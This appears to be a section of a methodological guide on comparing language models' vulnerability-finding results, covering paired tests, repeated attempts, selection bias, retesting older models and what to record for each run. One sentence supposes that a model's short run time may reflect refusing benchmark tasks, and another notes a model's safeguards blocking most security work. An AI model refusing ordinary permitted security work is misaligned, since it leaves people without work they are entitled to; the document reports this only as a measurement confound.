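(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.08 − 0.03)² ≈ 320

Most private benchmarks can't run that many attempts at each bug, so they can detect only large differences between models on a single bug, or smaller average differences across many bugs.

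Vercel's DeepsecBench has 231 known flaws, but even that is too few to separate its top two models. GPT-5.6 Sol found 71 and Claude Opus 5 found 65, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical error due to chance) is:

√(0.307 × 0.693/231 + 0.281 × 0.719/231) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points

The 95% interval for the difference ranges from Opus leading by about 6 points to Sol leading by about 11. Vercel reports the median of three runs, which should reduce the error a little. At this level of noise, a tester would need about 4,800 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

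### Comparing models bug by bug

That calculation doesn't account for both models having searched for the same flaws. In a paired comparison, the tester accounts for this by counting only the flaws that exactly one of the models found. If the models are equally good, each of these flaws is equally likely to have been found by either model.

A paired test can give a very different result from an unpaired one. If Sol found all 65 flaws that Opus found and 6 more, the p-value is 0.03. If the models had only 51 finds in common, Sol found 20 flaws that Opus missed and Opus found 14 that Sol missed, and the p-value is about 0.4. Vercel publishes only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. A tester can solve this without revealing any flaws by numbering them and publishing which numbers each model found.

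A paired comparison can also show that one case is responsible for a lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. If the group score was a plain average, the other four tasks together slightly favoured the configuration that lost. Each task's score combined the results of three runs.

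Repeated attempts at the same bug are not equivalent to attempts at different bugs. Neef and colleagues made 60 attempts with each model, but on only four bugs, one of which no model found. Treating the 60 attempts as 60 separate bugs would make the scores seem much more precise than they were.

Different bugs in one repository are not fully independent either. The same people often wrote the code, and a model that misunderstands how the project checks permissions may miss every flaw that depends on those checks. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in their repeated scans. When the model judged several places in the code together, its verdicts tended to change together, with a correlation of 0.71, while verdicts on places it judged separately were almost uncorrelated.

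Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. DeepsecBench averages 4.6 known flaws per file. If results for flaws in the same file were correlated at 0.3, the standard error of 4.2 points would rise to about 6.1. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does paired and clustered calculations.

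No such correction can show how the models would rank on another project, because all 50 files come from the same one. A developer who wants a general ranking would learn more from ten bugs in ten different projects than from ten bugs in one.

### Several attempts at the same bug

If a model has a probability p of finding a bug in one run, its probability of finding it at least once in k independent runs is:

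1 − (1 − p)^k

Ten runs would give o3 a 57% chance of finding the bug at least once, based on its rate of 8% per run, and Sonnet 3.7 a 26% chance, based on its rate of 3%. If Sonnet got ten attempts and o3 got one, Sonnet would be about three times as likely to find the bug, despite its lower rate per run. This is why Gemma 4's later results in Cooper's test, which included extra attempts, can't be compared with the other models' single runs.

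A fair comparison gives every model the same number of attempts or the same budget. In Wu and colleagues' test, one GPT-5.5 scan cost about $900, enough for five GPT-5 mini scans. They ran GPT-5 mini ten times. On average, five of those scans found 86% of everything the ten found together, and three found 76%.

The formula applies to one bug, and using a model's average recall as p can give a badly wrong answer. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. The formula would predict that it solved 88% within five attempts, but it actually solved 52.9%. It was very likely to solve some tasks and very unlikely to solve others, so retries helped less than the average suggests. A tester should therefore calculate the chance for each bug and then average the results. For a bug that a model found in c of m runs, the estimated chance of at least one find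 in k runs is:

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model found a bug in 2 of 10 runs, for example, its chance of finding it within three runs is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

The same records show how reliable a model is. Bjarnason and colleagues' agent solved only 15.5% of tasks on every one of five attempts. The average result of a single run is more useful to a developer who plans to scan once, while a developer who will combine several scans can use the chance that at least one of them finds the vulnerability.

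Retries also can't find vulnerabilities in code that the harness never passes to the model. The version of Pillow that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public. Their harness passed the code for only five of these to GPT-5 mini, which found one in a typical scan and four across all ten scans. More scans might have found the fifth, but not the other 16.

### Why the top score is probably too high

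The top model in a table is often there partly by luck. Suppose ten models each have a 40% chance of finding each of 20 flaws, and a developer runs each model once. They will find 8 flaws on average, but the best of the ten will typically find 11 or 12. The developer will conclude that one model has a recall of almost 60%, when all ten are equally good. If the developer then reruns that model, its score will probably fall, and it may look as though the provider has made the model worse.

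The same happens when a tester reports only the best of several prompts, or the highest score from several runs of one model. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, ten runs averaged 23.9% and the best reached 26.4%. Across all their configurations, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. An apparent improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to a lucky run.

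The tester can correct for this by running the winner again and reporting only the new score. Running it on new bugs is better than reusing the old ones, because the winner may also have been lucky in which bugs the test included.

### More bugs or more repeats

Miller's formulas also help a tester decide how to spend a fixed budget. If two models each make K attempts at each of n bugs, the variance of the measured gap between them (the square of its standard error) is:

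V/n + S/(nK)

V measures how much the true gap between the models varies from bug to bug, and S measures the randomness of their individual attempts. The S term depends only on the total number of attempts, nK, but the V term shrinks only if the tester adds bugs. If extra bugs cost nothing, more bugs are therefore always better than more repeats for the same number of attempts.

The table shows what 120 attempts per model can achieve. It assumes that the bugs are independent, that each model's chances of finding them are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Under these assumptions, V is 1/12 and S is 1/3.

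| Bugs | Attempts at each | Standard error of the gap | Gap the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 5.9 points | 17 points |
| 40 | 3 | 7.0 points | 20 points |
| 24 | 5 | 7.9 points | 22 points |
| 12 | 10 | 9.9 points | 28 points |

If finding, checking and preparing each real bug costs c, and one attempt at it by both models costs r, the best number of attempts per bug is about √(cS/(rV)). With the values above, a developer who spends $50 on each bug and $2 on each pair of attempts should have both models try each bug about ten times. If a pair of attempts also costs $50, the best number is about two.

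Many developers have a fixed set of bugs and can only run more attempts on each. With nine bugs and the same assumptions, going from one attempt per bug to ten reduces the standard error from about 22 points to 11. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 10, so there is little point in running many more than ten.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a stronger case for repeats. When he compared pairs of models on the same questions, randomness in their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing the results and averaging over repeats reduced the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4. These tests were not security audits, so a developer should measure V and S on their own corpus, for example by running two models five times each on the bugs they already have. If they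 care only about those bugs, V doesn't matter and they can use the whole budget for repeats.

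## Comparing models released weeks apart

A developer tests a model on 20 known bugs in April, and it finds 9. In June a rival model comes out and finds 12, so the developer switches to it.

During those eight weeks, the developer also rewrote the prompt after reading April's failures and made the harness retry dropped connections. Two bugs had wrong answers in the key, so the developer replaced them, and also switched to a newer judge model for scoring. Because the rival is cheaper, the developer set a higher token limit for each bug. After reading a few hundred reports, the developer had also become better at recognising a correct find described in an unexpected way. Any of these changes could account for three extra finds.

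Semgrep's results show how much the prompt alone can affect a model's recall. In earlier tests, Semgrep's product found 7 to 8 times as many real flaws as a model working from a prompt. By June 2026 its lead had fallen to 3.5 times because Semgrep had improved its comparison prompt, which roughly doubled the recall of the Opus and GPT models. Claude Opus 4.8 had a recall of 12.6% with the new prompt, so it would probably have had about 6% with the old one. A tester who used the old prompt for Opus 4.7 and the new one for Opus 4.8 could have reported that the newer model found twice as many flaws, even if the two were equally good.

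### Separating the model from the test

A tester can separate these effects by running the older model again when the new one comes out:

new model now − old model then = (new model now − old model now) + (old model now − old model then)

The first bracket compares the two models under the same conditions. The second shows how much the older model's score has changed since its first test, whether because the test or the service changed or by chance.

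On 14 August, Semgrep gave the open model GLM-5.3 an F1 score of 23.8%, 3.0 points below the 26.8% it listed for the older version, GLM-5.2. On 22 June, Semgrep had given GLM-5.2 a score of 39%. Comparing GLM-5.3's August score with GLM-5.2's June score would therefore show a drop of 15.2 points, but 12.2 of those points come from the fall in GLM-5.2's own score.

Semgrep doesn't explain that fall. The June result was the surprise of that test and came from a single run, so it may have been lucky. In August, Semgrep cautioned that the remaining 3 points might be ordinary variation and promised to run both versions several more times. Eleven days later, it published a lower score for GLM-5.3 and an unchanged score for GLM-5.2, and concluded that newer models are not reliably better. That may be true in general, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The table lists GLM-5.2 on Fireworks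 and GLM-5.3 on its developer's own service, so the host may account for some of the gap.

### Code that earlier tools have cleaned

When people test models on software still in use, the maintainers fix the flaws the first model finds. The next model then searches code with fewer flaws, and those that remain are harder to find.

Curl is a data-transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. On 6 May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report generated by Claude Mythos Preview that covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one of the five, a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and one was an ordinary bug.

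Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and he saw no evidence that it was much better at finding problems than earlier tools. But those tools, including AISLE's, ZeroPath's and OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg points out that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones.

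This effect can be large. For example, a program might contain 60 easy flaws, each of which a model has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. The first model would find about 52 flaws, and the maintainers would fix them, leaving 12 easy flaws and 36 hard ones. A second, equally good model searching the repaired code would find about 13.

Even a much better model would look worse if it were tested on the repaired code. With a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 30% chance of finding each hard one, it would have found 66 flaws in the original code, but it finds only about 22 in the repaired code. It still looks worse if recall is calculated on the remaining flaws, because most of those are hard. Its recall on the repaired code is 45%, compared with the first model's 52% on the original.

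The effect is smaller when models find different flaws. According to Mitchell, Echo gave its three models the same version of the code. On average, each model reported about 48 of the 121 issues. If every reported issue had been repaired before the next model searched, the last model would have found only the issues that neither of the others reported, which is about 33 on average, or 30% fewer.

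The curl scan found little of importance, but this is weak evidence about how Mythos compares with the earlier tools. Stenberg had no direct access to the model. Someone else ran the scan, and he didn't know how much computing it used. A reader asked whether he could run Mythos on an older version of curl for a fairer comparison, but he left that to others because he mostly cared about improving curl. The right experiment would have been to run Mythos on the version from before the first AI scans.

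The May result also didn't mean that curl had almost no flaws left. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in it. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all low-severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Five is more than the one confirmed in May, even though curl had fixed many other flaws in between.

We can't tell from these two counts whether the newer scanner was better, either. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses. The curl project merges about 11 changes a day, some of which may have introduced new flaws. The project had also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the team might have confirmed more than five vulnerabilities under the rules it used in May.

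### A pipeline that improves between models

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that a scan of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, which began in February 2026, covered nearly 6,000 files. The scan produced 112 reports and led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two versions later, Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs found with Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many.

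Some of this increase came from better tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and dramatically better techniques for using them. After fixing the first set of bugs Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. The harness could write and run test cases, so it could discard suspected bugs it couldn't reproduce.

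Mozilla developed this harness with Opus 4.6. Engineers first watched it work in a terminal and adjusted the prompts and logic. They then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and connected them to the systems that remove duplicates, assign severity and track fixes. By the time Mozilla got access to Mythos, it only had to swap the model. Mythos was therefore used from the start with a system that did not yet exist when Mozilla began working with Opus.

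Mozilla's figures for April allow a slightly better comparison. It fixed 423 security bugs that month:

- 271 were the announced Mythos finds in Firefox 150
- 41 came from outside reports
- 111 were other internal finds

Mozilla says the last group split roughly into thirds: bugs Mythos found that were fixed in other releases, bugs other models found in the same pipeline, and bugs found by other methods such as fuzzing. In the pipeline, Mythos therefore found about 308 of the bugs fixed in April, and other models found about 37.

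The ratio is about 8 to 1, but it still isn't a fair measure of the models because Mozilla doesn't say how much code each one searched or how much it spent on each. Other models had also helped to clean the code before Mozilla used Mythos, which left fewer bugs for it to find. Mozilla's engineers did find that better models improved every stage, from finding bugs to writing test cases and explaining the damage, so Mythos probably accounts for a good part of the difference. To find out how much, Mozilla could run the finished pipeline with Opus 4.6 on the version of Firefox from before the Mythos fixes.

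### Do rankings carry over to another test?

If two independent benchmarks ranked models in the same order, a developer could rely more on either one. Semgrep's August test and Vercel's DeepsecBench share seven models. The table shows each model's recall, taken from its best run where a benchmark lists several, and adds Semgrep's July results.

| Model | Semgrep, 22 July | Semgrep, 25 August | DeepsecBench, 27 July |
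|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | not listed | 38.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.0% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.6% | 24.4% | 14.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23.8% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0% | 14.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.0% | not listed | 17.7% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

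ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Semgrep's August test and DeepsecBench rank the bottom three models in the same order. Opus 5, Luna and Terra each differ by one place and Sol by three, so Σd² is 12 and Spearman's ρ is about 0.79. If the rankings were unrelated, agreement this close would happen about one time in 40.

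Sol is the main exception, coming first on Vercel's DeepsecBench and fourth on Semgrep's benchmark. The effort setting may partly explain this, since Sol's best DeepsecBench run used "xhigh". Using DeepsecBench's medium runs for all seven models moves Sol to second, behind Opus 5, and raises the correlation between the two benchmarks to about 0.88. The tasks also differ, because Semgrep tests only one kind of web flaw.

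Semgrep's July results do not show that agreement. Their correlation with DeepsecBench is about −0.11 across the seven models they share. Even Semgrep's own July and August tests, about five weeks apart, have a correlation of −0.49 across six models. Luna came last of the six in July and first in August.

Small changes could easily reorder the July results, because only six percentage points separated the six models. But Luna's recall rose by 15.5 points, about three times the standard error for two independent samples of 144 flaws, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Semgrep used a guided prompt and a simple harness in July, and it described the August test as the same standard benchmark. Something that affects recall probably changed between the tests, but readers can't tell whether it was the list of flaws, the scoring, the effort setting or the service.

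The two benchmarks appear to largely agree in the August table but not in the July one, so these results give little reason to expect a ranking from one benchmark to hold on another, particularly among models with similar scores.

Results can differ even more between tests of different skills. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relays a report that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public security benchmark, but did less well on other security tests. On Semgrep's test, GLM-5.3 scored below its predecessor. CyberGym's main task is to take a description of a flaw and write an input that triggers it, which is closer to exploiting than to auditing. The flaws it uses are mostly memory errors, which have little in common with the missing permission checks in Semgrep's test. Fable 5's safeguards also blocked most security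 work at that time, so GLM-5.3's lead over it means little unless the testers had them switched off.

Newer models also rank below older ones elsewhere. On BB Arena, Grok 4.7 solved 18 cases and Grok 4.6 solved 21, a difference small enough to be chance. Vals AI, a company that tests models, puts Claude Opus 5.5 in 40th place on a vulnerability benchmark with 55%, below the older Claude Sonnet 5 with 62%. GPT-6 Astra is 45th with 41%. Vals AI lists a time of about 4 minutes for Astra and 17 for Sonnet 5. The shorter time may mean that Astra stopped early or refused some tasks.

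DeepsecBench's July results and Semgrep's August results both predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. A developer can't use either set to choose between those two models. Results for earlier versions are also a poor guide to how the two would rank.

### Running old and new models together

A developer can avoid most of these problems by retesting the older model alongside each new one. Semgrep did this in July, when it compared the three new GPT-5.6 models with GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark.

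The developer first freezes the corpus and harness by saving an exact copy of the vulnerable code, the answer key, the prompt and the scoring rules. Every run gets a fresh copy of the code, so a model never sees an earlier model's repairs or reports.

Freezing the harness is harder when it includes a company's own agent, because the company keeps updating the agent. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, found that Astra wrote secure code in 34.1% of tasks, compared with 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both in Codex. Unless both models ran in the same version of Codex, some of the gain may have come from changes to the agent. The test covered writing code, but an audit would have the same problem. A developer who can't install the old version of an agent should run the older model in the new version too.

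The scoring can also change. Compagna explains, for example, that Endor Labs added its inspection of successive edits when it tested Fable 5.1. An older model would have an advantage if its earlier solutions had not gone through the same inspection.

A developer can still improve a frozen test. If the developer writes a better prompt, they should run both models with it, and they can report scores for the old and new prompts separately. It also helps to spend some time tuning a prompt for each model on practice bugs outside the test, because a prompt refined for months on the older model may suit that model best.

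Rerunning one older model is not enough to correct all the old scores. Opus 4.8's recall fell by 6.7 points between Semgrep's July and August tests. A tester who assumed that every model would fall by the same amount would have expected Luna's August recall to be about 12%, but it was 34.5%. Rerunning an older model gives a fair comparison with that model only, so the developer should rerun every model that is still a realistic choice.

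The order of the runs matters too, because a provider's service may change during the day or week. If the service steadily improves while the developer runs the old model twice and then the new one twice, the new model has an advantage because it ran later. Running them in the order old, new, new, old gives both models the same average position, which cancels out a steady change but not a sudden one. For a longer test, the developer can randomise the order within each pair of runs.

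### Reporting changes bug by bug

Total scores hide which bugs a new model gained and which it lost. If two models each attempt 20 bugs once, the developer can report the results like this:

| | Newer model found it | Newer model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Older model found it | 8 | 2 |
| Older model missed it | 5 | 5 |

The newer model leads by 13 to 10, but it missed two bugs that the older one found. Those two are worth more attempts with both models. If the newer model keeps missing them, the developer might want to use both models.

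In *I Tested Claude Fable 5 Against Private Benchmarks It Has Never Seen*, the developer Khallad used a small private collection of bugs from his own projects. Fable 5 missed one that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had caught. His test covers general debugging, and one bug doesn't show which model is better, but a total score would not have revealed this miss.

Semgrep's comparison of its product with Mythos partly reports results bug by bug. Semgrep ran both on identical versions of four projects, and its product found 63 flaws that Mythos missed. The product found 40 of these in all three of its runs, so most of them were not chance finds from a single run. But Semgrep did not publish how many flaws Mythos found that its product missed, and a paired test needs both numbers.

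Listing results by bug also shows how many bugs in a corpus separate the models. In July, Semgrep scanned one project with 27 known flaws five times with each of five models. All five models found 4 of the flaws, and none found 19 others. Only the remaining 4 showed any difference in which flaws the models found. The 19 missed flaws are still worth keeping because a future model may find some of them.

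### When the older model or the bugs are gone

Before a provider retires a model, the developer should run it alongside one that will remain available. If model A is retired in May, the developer can compare A with B in April and B with C in June, then add the two differences:

estimated lead of C over A = (C − B in June) + (B − A in April)

This chain is less precise than a direct comparison. If the two differences are independent and each has a standard error of 7 points, their sum has a standard error of about 10 points. The chain also assumes that any changes to the test between April and June would have affected A and B equally, and Semgrep's results show how wrong that assumption can be. The chain therefore works best with a frozen corpus and harness.

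An open model makes a good link in such a chain because the developer can keep a copy of it. It should score in the middle of the range, since a model that finds almost everything or almost nothing won't show whether the test has become easier or harder.

If no model was run on both the old test and the new one, the developer can rescore A's saved reports under the current matching rule. This removes differences in scoring but not in the prompt or harness. A's result is therefore still a historical score, and a small gap between A and C isn't enough to conclude that C is better.

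Regularly replacing the bugs causes a similar problem, because one month's bugs may be harder than another's. Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026) retests the latest models on each month's new bugs. If an older model finds 16 of April's 20 bugs and a newer one finds 13 of June's, the older model seems better, even if it would find only 10 of June's. The useful monthly figure is therefore the gap between models on that month's bugs. A developer can average those gaps over several months if the same two models ran each month.

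A developer who also keeps a fixed group of old bugs, to check for changes in the harness or service, should report results on the old and fresh bugs separately. If a new model has a large lead on the old bugs but none on the fresh ones, memorization is a likely explanation.

### The minimum record of a run

All of this depends on knowing exactly what happened in the earlier test. The record below is the minimum that would let someone with access to the corpus repeat that test.

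| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact version of each project and the files the model could open |
| Answer key | Its version or hash, and any bugs added, removed or corrected |
| Model | The name returned with each answer, the host, effort setting and temperature |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, and whether another model could answer instead |
| Harness | Its version, the full prompt, tools, network access, and limits on time, tokens and spending |
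| Scoring | The matching rule, any judge model with its prompt and settings, and who checked the results |
| Each attempt | Date and time, bug number, result, cost, and the model's complete report and log |

Evaluators should record each attempt as a full find, a partial find, a miss, a refusal or a crash. If the harness retried a failed attempt, the record should include both tries. Otherwise, a model that crashes often will get extra chances that nobody can see.

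Official testers record some of these details. In its evaluation of Kimi K3, NIST states that it tested American closed models with their safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them enabled. Without that note, a developer who got lower scores from the public versions might think NIST had made a mistake or the models had got worse. NIST also gives 95% confidence intervals.

The record should also include prices and token counts. Semgrep put GLM-5.2's cost at about $0.17 per real flaw in June and $0.23 in August. With prices and token counts, a reader could tell whether the price had gone up, the model had used more tokens, or it had found fewer flaws for the same money.

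The harness can save nearly all of this automatically. The owner of a private benchmark can publish the record with numbers in place of the bugs' names, and withhold the code, answer key, reports and logs. Keeping those files lets the owner rescore a model's reports even after the model has been retired and can't be run again.
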